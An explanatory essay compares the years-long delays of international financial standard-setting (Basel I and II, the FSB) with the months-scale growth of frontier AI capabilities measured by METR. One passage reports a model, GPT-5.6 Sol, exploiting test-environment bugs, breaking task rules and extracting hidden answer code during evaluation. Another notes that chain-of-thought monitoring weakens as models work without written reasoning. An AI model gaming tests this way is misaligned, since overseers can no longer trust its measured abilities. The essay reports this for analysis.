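# Can Consensus Standards Keep Pace with AI? Delay in International Standard-Setting, from the Basel Accords to Frontier AI

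## What a consensus standard is and where the time goes

A consensus standard is a common rule that an international body adopts when no member objects, without a binding vote. Much of international financial regulation consists of such standards. National regulators meet, agree on a text and then put it into their own law, though no outside authority can make them do so. A body that works this way is called a standard-setting network. The best-known example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the global rules for banks.

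Rules made this way often take years to agree on and more years to become law. Whether this delay matters depends on how fast what they regulate changes, and the abilities of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date) change within months.

### The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

In May 1974 Franklin National Bank collapsed in the United States. Bankhaus Herstatt, a small German bank that had speculated on currencies, failed the same year. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* attributes what followed more to Herstatt. In September the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of the main industrial countries, decided to set up a standing committee of bank supervisors, which first met in February 1975, according to the Basel Committee's own account. The Committee at first exchanged information and worked to settle which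 country should supervise a bank's foreign branches. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Many countries send both their central bank and a separate supervisor, and the United States has four seats, according to the list in the Committee's *Organisation and governance*.

The Basel Committee's charter (2018) sets out how it makes standards. Experts from the member institutions do the technical work in working groups, which support a few permanent groups. The Committee itself generally meets three times a year and decides by consensus. It must publish every draft standard for public comment, normally for 90 days, or 45 for a technical amendment. For major decisions it also seeks the endorsement of its oversight body, the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision, where the heads of the member institutions sit. The Committee can finish one piece of work on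 a subject while starting another. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to its framework for the largest global banks, aimed at "window dressing" (shrinking a balance sheet around the reporting date), and opened a consultation on how that framework measures banks.

None of these steps is long. With a 90-day consultation and three meetings a year, the Committee could finish a standard well within a year if its members agreed from the start. The process takes years because of the time spent reaching agreement and the time spent on what follows.

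Implementation is up to the members, because the Committee's decisions have no legal force. The Basel Committee (2001) wrote that they "were never intended to have" any, and the Basel Committee (2026) repeated the point in a February press release. Members commit to writing each standard into domestic rules by a date the Committee sets, but this is a promise between regulators. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that the charter is not a treaty and the Committee has no legal personality. Member and non-member countries still widely implement the standards.

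The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a broader remit. The G20, the forum of the largest economies, set it up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation across countries and sectors. Its members include finance ministries, central banks, regulators and the Basel Committee itself. Banking, insurance and securities markets each have their own international standard-setter. The FSB looks for risks that fall between these bodies, coordinates their work and reports to the G20 on whether countries have done what they agreed to. It also works by consensus and cannot bind anyone.

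### Bank capital in one example

The Committee's best-known rules concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. For example, under the Committee's first capital accord, now called Basel I, a bank that has lent 100 to companies needs capital of at least 8 and can borrow the other 92 from depositors and other creditors. If loans worth 5 go bad, the capital shrinks to 3 and the depositors are still safe, but if loans worth 10 go bad, the bank can no longer repay everybody.

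The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the text of the accord, required at least half of the 8 to be the owners' money, meaning shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. Weaker forms of capital could make up the rest, including up to 2 of long-term debt whose holders are repaid after depositors. The 8% applied to assets weighted by risk. Loans to private companies counted in full. Home mortgages counted for half, so 100 of them required capital of 4, and bonds of the governments of industrial countries normally counted for nothing.

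### Four stages, with Basel I as the illustration

The implementation lag is the time from when a problem appears to when a rule about it binds firms. It has four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Basel I | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Regulators come to accept that a problem needs a common rule | From the debt crisis of 1982 to the start of work on capital in 1984 | 2 years |
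| Negotiation | The members agree on a text | From 1984 to July 1988, with public consultation from December 1987 | 4 years |
| Transposition | Each member turns the text into national law | From July 1988 to the American and European rules of 1989 | 1 to 1½ years |
| Phase-in | Firms have a period of grace before the rule binds in full | To the end of 1992 | 3 years |

Basel I was created because large international banks had too little capital for the risks they ran. This problem became hard to ignore in 1982, when the Latin American debt crisis put the solvency of many lenders in doubt. One could also count the delay from an earlier date, which would make it longer. American banks' capital had been shrinking relative to their assets since the 1960s, and *Supervisors against regulation?* (2020) traces the Committee's handling of country risk, the risk of lending to borrowers in a particular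 foreign country, back to 1976.

In 1983 the US Congress, while debating a larger American contribution to the International Monetary Fund, demanded a review of bank capital rules. It also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, because it feared that American banks would otherwise be at a disadvantage. Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, raised the matter with the central bank governors in Basel in 1984 and suggested a simple minimum for capital of 5% of total assets. The governors refused, but the Committee began that year to compare the capital of large banks under several definitions, which started the negotiation.

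*Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* (Lichtenstein, 1988) describes a conflict of interest that discouraged countries from acting alone. Every government wanted sound international banks, but each also wanted its own banks to earn more than their foreign rivals. When American regulators proposed risk-based capital requirements, the banks objected that their foreign competitors would not have to meet them. The American authorities and the Bank of England then worked out a joint proposal, announced in January 1987, and Japan joined later that year. The whole Committee had a draft by December.

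*How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* treats the Anglo-American deal as a fait accompli that greatly accelerated the talks. Historians disagree about how much other factors mattered. Ethan Kapstein stressed American and British leadership, while Alexis Drach found that most European countries also wanted better-capitalised banks and more uniform rules. Lichtenstein makes clear that the American agencies, which had already published a proposal, put off final action until more countries had joined. Seeking consensus can thus delay regulation in a country that is ready to act, and the Committee's own calendar does not show that delay.

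The negotiation took about four years, counting from the start of the capital work in 1984. Lichtenstein put it at less than two years, which she thought an extraordinary achievement, but she counted from a 1986 Committee paper that had only encouraged coordination.

Consensus here required only that nobody block the text, even if some members were dissatisfied, and the members achieved it by allowing options and national discretion. Suggestions of a 10% ratio in 1985 and 9% in 1987 gave way to 8%, when most banks already stood somewhere between 7% and 10%. One country wanted only core capital to count, and the Committee noted its view in a footnote and went ahead. Members could not agree how to measure credit risk on swaps and options, so the Committee allowed either of two methods. The Basel Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence* lists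 further adjustments that resulted from the public consultation. For example, the Committee extended the lower weight for mortgages from owner-occupied homes to rented ones, since some members had few owner-occupiers. It refused requests to loosen the definition of capital.

Countries wrote the accord into their own rules fairly quickly. According to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*, the four American agencies finalised their rules in 1989. That same year, the European Community adopted two directives that put most of the accord into European law, though member states then had to bring their own rules into line. Some countries could implement the accord without new legislation.

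Banks had to reach a capital ratio of 7.25% by the end of 1990 and 8% by the end of 1992. The phase-in began the day the Committee issued the text, so it ran while countries were putting the standard into national law, and a slow legislature did not automatically delay the final date. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the G10 banks with substantial international business were meeting the minimum. The standard took full effect about ten years after the debt crisis, and four and a half of those years came after the members had settled the text.

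### Lag and shelf life

A long lag does not by itself make a rule useless. If the regulated activity hardly changes, a rule can arrive late and then serve for decades. Shelf life is how long a rule stays fit for its purpose before the thing it governs has outgrown it. A standard keeps pace if its shelf life, counted from the day the members settle the text, is longer than the time it still needs to take effect:

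*shelf life > remaining transposition and phase-in*

When transposition and phase-in overlap, as they did for Basel I, the overlapping months are counted once, so the right-hand side is the time from the settled text to the day the rule is fully binding.

Basel I passes the test. It took four and a half years to take effect, and almost eleven years passed between the text and June 1999, when the Committee proposed to replace it with what became Basel II. The proposal was in part a response to financial innovations such as securitisation, the bundling of loans into tradable securities. The accord was therefore fully in force for more than six years before the Committee proposed a replacement. A stricter test would end its shelf life in January 1996, when the Committee added a capital charge for market risk, meaning losses from movements in the prices of bonds, shares, currencies and commodities.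 That shelf life would be seven and a half years, still three years longer than the accord needed to take effect. The Committee also amended the accord in November 1991, before the final deadline, but that amendment settled which loan-loss reserves could count as capital, a point it had deliberately left open in 1988.

These dates probably overstate Basel I's shelf life. Regulators tend to propose a replacement some time after firms have outgrown the old rule, so June 1999 is closer to the latest possible end of that shelf life than to the most likely one. Estimating a new standard's shelf life is harder, because it has to be done in advance.

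Recognition and negotiation affect the inequality, although neither is a term in it. If the drafters describe an industry as it stood when they began, a slow negotiation leaves the text with a shorter shelf life. The problem also has no common rule during either stage. The test is lenient, since a standard that binds in full for only one month before becoming obsolete would pass.

### Why the question arises for AI

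Several proposals for governing AI are modeled on international standard-setters. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketched an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards and help countries adopt them. It cited as one precedent the Financial Action Task Force, the network that writes rules against money laundering. The Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board based on the FSB. A Microsoft volume on global AI governance includes the Basel and FSB bodies among its institutional analogies, along with the regimes for aviation and nuclear energy. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposed an early warning and response system for frontier AI. Its name comes from macroprudential regulation, which oversees the financial system as a whole.

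Frontier AI is now on the financial networks' own agenda. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, published *When machines attack*, in which Yong (2026) called frontier models a game changer for cyber threats because they can find critical vulnerabilities and develop working attacks on their own. On 31 August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about these models and called on authorities to support their safe release.

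The Basel model is attractive because governments face much the same conflict over AI that Lichtenstein described for banks: each wants the technology to be safe and its own firms to stay ahead. But a rule about AI models could be out of date after a wait of four and a half years, which took up less than half of Basel I's useful life. The supervisors who met in Basel also started with real authority at home, as Drach (2018) stresses in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, so transposition often meant changing rules they already administered. By contrast, many jurisdictions have no effective procedures for managing the development and release of frontier models, a gap that Bailey's letter raised, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. Regulators there would need to obtain the powers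 before they could begin to transpose a standard.

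## How fast frontier AI changes over the life of a standard

Almost eleven years passed between the text of Basel I and the proposal to replace it. Estimating the same interval for an AI rule requires knowing how much the models change over months and years. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

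### How METR measures time horizon

To measure how long each task takes people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, or expert estimates where it has no reliable human times. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it work through a task step by step, then attempts each task six times, and software scores most of the results.

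Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve is logistic, so it falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply the curve falls, then:

*probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

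When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

In a January note on the horizon's limitations, METR (2026) stressed that it refers to how long tasks take people. People often misread it as the time an AI system can work alone, but agents usually finish much faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on each one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

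### The newest figures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks. METR's 2025 estimates put the horizon's doubling time at about seven months over the long run and about four months more recently. On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks, on which the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023.

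Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives a slightly revised doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. It lists these horizons for recent models:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
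| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

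METR published its newest measurements, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, lies inside the interval around the earlier fit.

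The trend has predicted well over short periods. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extended it from models released up to April and projected that it would reach a work week around December 2026, about when METR reported one. The paper still called its dates an extrapolation, not a forecast.

### Growth over a regulator's calendar

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a lag of *L* months it grows by this factor:

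*growth = 2^(L/d)*

Basel II took 60 months from the first proposal in June 1999 to the agreed text in June 2004. With a doubling time of four months, that is 15 doublings, or about 33,000-fold growth. Basel III took 27 months from the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 to the text of December 2010. For comparison, the table also includes a single year and the 54 months between the text of Basel I and its full effect.

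| Lag | d = 7 months (2025, long run) | d = 4 months (2025, recent) | d = 129 days (range for 104–158 days) | d = 3.6 months (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3-fold | 8-fold | 7-fold (5 to 11) | 10-fold |
| Lehman to Basel III text, 27 months | 14-fold | 108-fold | 83-fold (37 to 240) | 180-fold |
| Basel I text to full effect, 54 months | 210-fold | 12,000-fold | 6,800-fold (1,400 to 57,000) | 33,000-fold |
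| Basel II proposal to text, 60 months | 380-fold | 33,000-fold | 18,000-fold (3,000 to 190,000) | 100,000-fold |

The horizon grows substantially even during the short steps of the process. It roughly doubles between consecutive meetings of the Basel Committee and grows by about 60% during a 90-day public consultation.

The larger numbers only illustrate how a lag compounds and are not forecasts. A task 18,000 times as long as a work week would take one person about 350 years. METR has no tasks that long, and it is unclear what success on one would mean. Exponential growth also magnifies any error in the doubling time, which is why the range for Basel II runs from 3,000 to 190,000.

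The doubling time could also change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizon and more computing power for the rest, so growth could slow if companies ran short of chips or money. There is also evidence that AI progress is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at that company. Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index (a combination of standard tests) have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,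 or AI that builds better AI.) METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration but found no decisive evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. A similar, lasting speedup in time horizons would have a large effect. Halving the doubling time would square the growth factor, turning the 83-fold growth over the 27 months to Basel III into almost 7,000-fold growth.

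Finally, neither the difficulty of a task nor the danger of a model that can do it rises in proportion to the task's length. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability has equal steps, in the way that each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found in METR's data that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI systems as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

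### Releases and jumps

Regulators face individual model releases, which a smooth curve hides. The six models in the table of horizons came from three companies within six months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview on 7 April and Mythos 5 on 9 June. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.4 in March, and METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6 Astra. At this rate, each leading company releases a new top model every two or three months, so a body that met as often as the Basel Committee would usually find at least one new model from each company when it met.

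METR also has trouble keeping up. It needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it does not measure every release. When Metavert read the data in October, METR's page still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon.

Some new models also perform well above the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (exploit development). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a step up over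 earlier models. On one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The jump did not clearly extend to finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, so the organisations may have searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The evidence for a jump is therefore good for automated exploits but weak for finding flaws. A regulator who had planned a rule on automated exploits around the trend would still have had seven months less than expected.

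*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a jump in a different ability, doing long tasks without writing out any reasoning. Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer (a chain of thought, or CoT), and developers can read it to check what a model is doing. Based on measurements up to April 2026, the same researchers' median forecast was that the length of task models can do without a CoT could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes already. The tests are almost too easy for the model, so the researchers allow for anything from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes would be well ahead of their forecast.

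### Objections to the measurements

Benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its January suite, where only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more. Horizons also depend on the curve used to estimate them. In March, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

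Cheating makes the numbers even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of a task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if these attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

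These are serious problems for judging what a particular model can do, but they matter less for growth over a lag, because the formula contains only the doubling time. If METR had overstated every horizon threefold, the ratio between any two of them would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reran METR's calculations in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with the uncertainty in the human times included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

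The gap between test tasks and real jobs is a harder problem. METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have a result that software can check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" a year earlier, but it does not expect to find a clear trend for such work soon.

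Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, internal work would reach the same horizons about five doublings later, or 21 months at 129 days each, which is much less time than Basel II spent in negotiation. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. If that continues, the growth factors in the table are too high for real work, and there is more time to set rules about what AI does in ordinary workplaces. A few months of data from one company cannot establish that the gap is widening, and critics have replied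 that Naam's index may be a poor way to extend METR's figures and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

For many dangerous uses, however, the test tasks are fairly close to the real tasks. For example, an attacker can check whether an exploit works.

### Which rules the pace threatens

The pace matters most for rules that contain a fact about what models can do at the time of writing. An example is a rule that requires developers to run a named set of tests and take precautions if a model passes. Such a test stops being useful when all new models pass it. If it reaches *R* times as far as the best model of the day, then:

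*shelf life = d × log₂(R)*

METR's suite shows how short a shelf life can be. When the suite was released in January, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about 6 hours and the suite could measure up to 16, so *R* was about 2.7. At 129 days per doubling, the formula gives a shelf life of six months. The suite lasted a little over three, because Mythos Preview reached the ceiling and METR added its warning about unreliable measurements on 8 May. METR could respond by writing longer tasks, but a consensus standard with the same tests in its text would have to go back to the members. To outlast a wait as long as Basel I's, the tests would need to measure horizons 6,800 times as long as that of the best model when they were written.

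The same problem affects lists of dangerous abilities, thresholds that use computing power as a stand-in for ability, and rules that depend on a particular method of control. For example, a duty to monitor models by reading their written reasoning gives less protection once models can do half an hour's work without writing out their reasoning.

Other duties do not depend on how capable a model is. A developer can report serious incidents, keep records and give inspectors access in the same way whether its best model has a horizon of an hour or a month. A duty to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it, arguably becomes more important as models improve. But the details of such a duty can become outdated. If a standard gave companies 30 days to fix known security flaws, better automated exploits could make that deadline too long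 within a single model generation. Epoch AI expects that wide access to models like Mythos would require much faster fixes.

Durable duties easily pass the shelf-life test, but a slow process delays when they begin to apply. Companies have no common duty to report incidents, for instance, until an incident-reporting standard takes effect. At the 2026 release rate, a leading company would release around ten new top models in the 27 months it took to produce just the text of Basel III.

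## Why Basel II took six years to negotiate

Basel II took 60 months to negotiate, counting from the first proposal in June 1999, or almost six years counting from September 1998, when the Basel Committee announced that it would review Basel I. The Committee decided fairly early what kind of rules it wanted. It spent most of the remaining time deciding how much capital those rules would require and which banks and countries would bear the cost.

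### The flaws in Basel I and the precedent of 1996

Basel I required a bank to hold as much capital for a loan to a secure large company as for a retail customer's overdraft, although the overdraft was riskier and earned more. *Reforming Global Banking Standards*, by the political scientist Ranjit Lall, describes how this encouraged banks to take more risk without holding more capital. Banks could also securitise a pool of loans and guarantee the buyers against losses, which lowered the banks' required capital but left them with the risk. Capital levels rose after Basel I came into effect but were falling again by the late 1990s. According to *Basel III A* (McNamara, Piontek and Metrick, 2014), the financial crises in Asia in 1997 and Russia in 1998 made the problem more urgent.

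Large banks wanted regulators to rely on the banks' own measurements of risk, and the Committee had already agreed to this for market risk. In 1993 it proposed fixed formulas, but the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby group for major banks, objected that the formulas ignored the more sophisticated models banks were using. These models estimate value-at-risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as one day in a hundred. When the Committee tested the models, banks calculated quite different capital requirements for the same portfolio. The Committee still accepted the models in 1995, and the market risk amendment of January 1996 took effect at the end of 1997.

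There was soon reason to doubt the models. In early 1999 the American bank Bankers Trust reported that its trading losses had exceeded its model's estimate on five days in one quarter. Losses were supposed to exceed that estimate on only one trading day in a hundred, or less than once in a quarter of about 63 trading days. Lall found no sign that the Committee reconsidered the models when it began drafting Basel II that year.

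Models of credit risk are even harder to check. The law professor Daniel Tarullo, who later became a governor of the Federal Reserve, explained why to the US Senate in *Prepared Statement of Daniel K. Tarullo* (2005). Market prices change daily, so a bank can quickly compare its forecasts with its results. But defaults are rare and tend to cluster in bad times. Banks generally had less than a decade of useful data, and it came from years without a serious recession.

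### Five years of drafts

The Basel Committee's *Consultative paper on a new capital adequacy framework* (1999) proposed three "pillars": minimum capital requirements, review of each bank by its supervisor, and public disclosure. Most banks would use ratings from credit rating agencies to weight their loans. Some could eventually use their own internal ratings, but the Committee left the details for later.

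According to Tarullo, large banks criticised the draft for repeating many of Basel I's flaws, and the Committee then shifted its focus to internal ratings. This meant writing a second, much more elaborate set of rules. Euromoney reported that four sub-committees did most of the work, and that the largest had at least six sub-committees of its own. They produced a 541-page proposal in January 2001.

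Under the internal-ratings approach, a bank calculates its capital requirement by putting estimates into a formula that regulators wrote. The formula has four inputs: the probability that the borrower defaults, the amount the borrower would then owe, the share of that amount the bank would lose, and the loan's remaining maturity. In the "foundation" version, supervisors supply some of these numbers, while in the "advanced" version the bank estimates them all.

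The Committee published its first full schedule in January 2001, alongside its proposal, *The New Basel Capital Accord*. It changed the schedule repeatedly until its May 2004 announcement, *Consensus achieved on Basel II proposals*.

| Announcement | Planned text | Planned start | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | End of 2001 | 2004 | First schedule |
| June 2001 | 2002 | 2005 | More than 250 comments; capital levels needed adjustment |
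| December 2001 | No new date | No new date | Extra impact study before the next draft |
| July 2002 | End of 2003 | End of 2006 | Changes for small firms; another impact study to come |
| October 2003 | Mid-2004 | No change announced | More than 200 comments; treatment of expected losses reopened |
| May 2004 | June 2004 | End of 2006, or end of 2007 for the most advanced methods | Another year of testing for those methods |

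Public consultation accounts for only part of the delay. The Committee gave the public about ten months to comment on the first proposal, four and a half on the second and three on the third, *The New Basel Capital Accord* (April 2003). A further consultation on expected losses took almost three months. Together these periods cover about 20 of the 60 months. The longest gap, 27 months, was between the second and third proposals, while the Committee repeatedly recalculated its formulas and negotiated over the treatment of small firms.

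### Recalculating after every test

The Committee wanted average capital requirements to stay about the same, with a modest reduction for banks that adopted the more advanced methods. A change to any one formula could upset this balance. The Committee therefore asked banks to apply the draft rules to their own loans and report the results, in what it called quantitative impact studies (QIS).

The Basel Committee's *Overview of Basel II impact studies* describes two impact studies in 2001 (QIS 2 and QIS 2.5) and a third from October 2002 (QIS 3). After QIS 2, the Committee concluded that the foundation approach needed lower requirements to give banks a reason to adopt it. It tested possible changes in QIS 2.5, according to its *Results of Quantitative Impact Study 2.5* (2002). By then the next draft was late. In *Progress towards completion of the new Basel Capital Accord* (2001), the Committee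 had announced that it would run another full study to check the effect of the whole package before consulting again. More than 350 banks from 43 countries took part in that study, QIS 3, according to Financial Regulation International's *Capital Consultation*.

Even then the Committee reopened a basic part of the design. If a bank lends 100 to a borrower with a 2% chance of default, and would lose 45% of the loan in a default, its expected loss is:

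*100 × 2% × 45% = 0.9*

Banks normally cover expected losses with provisions and hold capital for losses beyond them. Because accounting rules for provisions differed between countries, the drafts had required capital against both expected and unexpected losses as a compromise. After complaints about the third draft, the members agreed in Madrid in October 2003 to base the capital formula on unexpected losses alone, as the Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2003) set out. Banks would compare their provisions with their expected losses separately. This was more logical, but it changed the total capital required again. The Committee estimated that it would have to multiply the results of the internal-ratings formulas by 1.06 to keep capital at its target level.

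The studies caught errors that would otherwise have become law, but the Committee never got a firm answer from them. After the 2004 text appeared, an American study (part of QIS 4) showed average minimum requirements falling by 15.5% at banks using the advanced approach. Tarullo reported that requirements fell by at least a quarter at half the participating bank holding companies, and that each American study had surprised the regulators. The Committee ran a fifth study in late 2005, and *QIS5 results released* put the average reduction at 6.8% for large international banks. All the studies relied on data from mostly good years, so repeating them could not show how the formulas would perform in a severe crisis.

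### Small firms, credit cards and the American agencies

Some formulas mattered much more to one country than to another. Germany's economy depends heavily on small and medium-sized firms, the *Mittelstand*, which borrow from banks. Early drafts would have required banks to hold a lot of capital against these loans, which could have made them expensive. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, who faced an election in September 2002, threatened to veto Basel II, according to *Germany drops objections to Basel II after SME solution*. *Basel regulators hope for SME solution by mid-June* reported that Japan, Italy and Spain also wanted special treatment for small firms.

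The Basel Committee (2002) settled the matter that July by lowering the capital requirement for loans to firms with annual sales under €50 million by up to 20%, and by about 10% on average. Banks could treat loans of less than €1 million to small firms like consumer loans, which had even lower requirements. The regulators had a technical justification that did not depend on the German election. They reasoned that a loan to one small firm is riskier, but losses on thousands of such loans are more predictable than losses on a few large ones. The veto threat still shows how the need for consensus let a domestic campaign in one country hold up rules for all the others.

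Credit cards caused a similar problem near the end of the negotiations. The Committee adopted a separate formula for them in July 2002 but reopened it in October 2003. American Banker's *Basel II Nears Endgame* reported that the capital required for unused credit lines was still the hardest open issue in spring 2004, and quoted a complaint of "Basel fatigue".

The United States wanted to apply Basel II only to its largest banks, which would use the advanced approach. Smaller American banks would then have had to compete with large ones that needed less capital for the same loans. America's Community Bankers, which represented many of them, complained about this in 2001, but Lall found that these banks had joined the discussion too late to change the basic design. The US agencies also disagreed among themselves. Some members of Congress introduced a bill to make them agree on a common position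 for the Basel talks, according to testimony on the House Financial Services Committee's website.

### From the agreed text to national law

The central bank governors and heads of supervision endorsed the text on 26 June 2004, but the Committee had put off several questions about banks' trading books, the securities and derivatives they hold to trade rather than to keep. The Committee and the international body of securities regulators dealt with these questions in July 2005. In June 2006 the Committee combined both texts and the surviving parts of the older rules into one comprehensive version.

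National start dates then diverged. The Committee planned for the simpler approaches to start at the end of 2006 and the most advanced a year later. It also allowed non-member countries to wait if they had more urgent work. *The Global Implementation of Basel II* (2024) interprets even the removal of "Accord" from the final title as a move away from treating adoption as a single act of signing up.

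The European Union had adopted Basel II by mid-2007, but the United States had not, even though its agencies could change capital rules without a new law. In September 2005 the agencies postponed implementation because they could not tell how far capital would fall. They agreed on final rules only in November 2007, after a long dispute between the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, according to *US Basel II Implementation* (2007), on the blog The Finanser. By then the subprime mortgage crisis had begun. Banks using the advanced approach had to run the old and new calculations side by side for a year before switching, so no American commercial bank was using Basel II to set its minimum capital when Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

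### What the delay cost

While the Committee negotiated, banks expanded their securitisation business, trading books and use of credit derivatives (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults). A faster process might have brought these activities under better rules before they grew so large. The extra years also gave the industry time to argue for lower requirements, and it succeeded on several points.

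Securitisation is the clearest case. Banks divide the securities backed by a pool of loans into layers called tranches, and the safest tranches get the best credit ratings. In the 1999 proposal, a tranche with the top AAA rating had a risk weight of 20%. According to Lall, by 2004 the weight had fallen to 7% for senior AAA tranches held by banks using internal ratings. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, a bank holding $100 million of these tranches would have needed $1.6 million of capital under the first proposal but $560,000 under the final text. Highly rated tranches later caused some of the largest losses of the crisis.

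The Committee also dropped a proposed capital charge for credit derivatives in September 2001, after the derivatives industry objected. It required little capital for trading books because the industry had argued that banks could quickly sell the assets in them. A former Committee member told Lall, "In good times, it's hard to go against the banks." Many trading-book assets became almost impossible to sell in the crisis.

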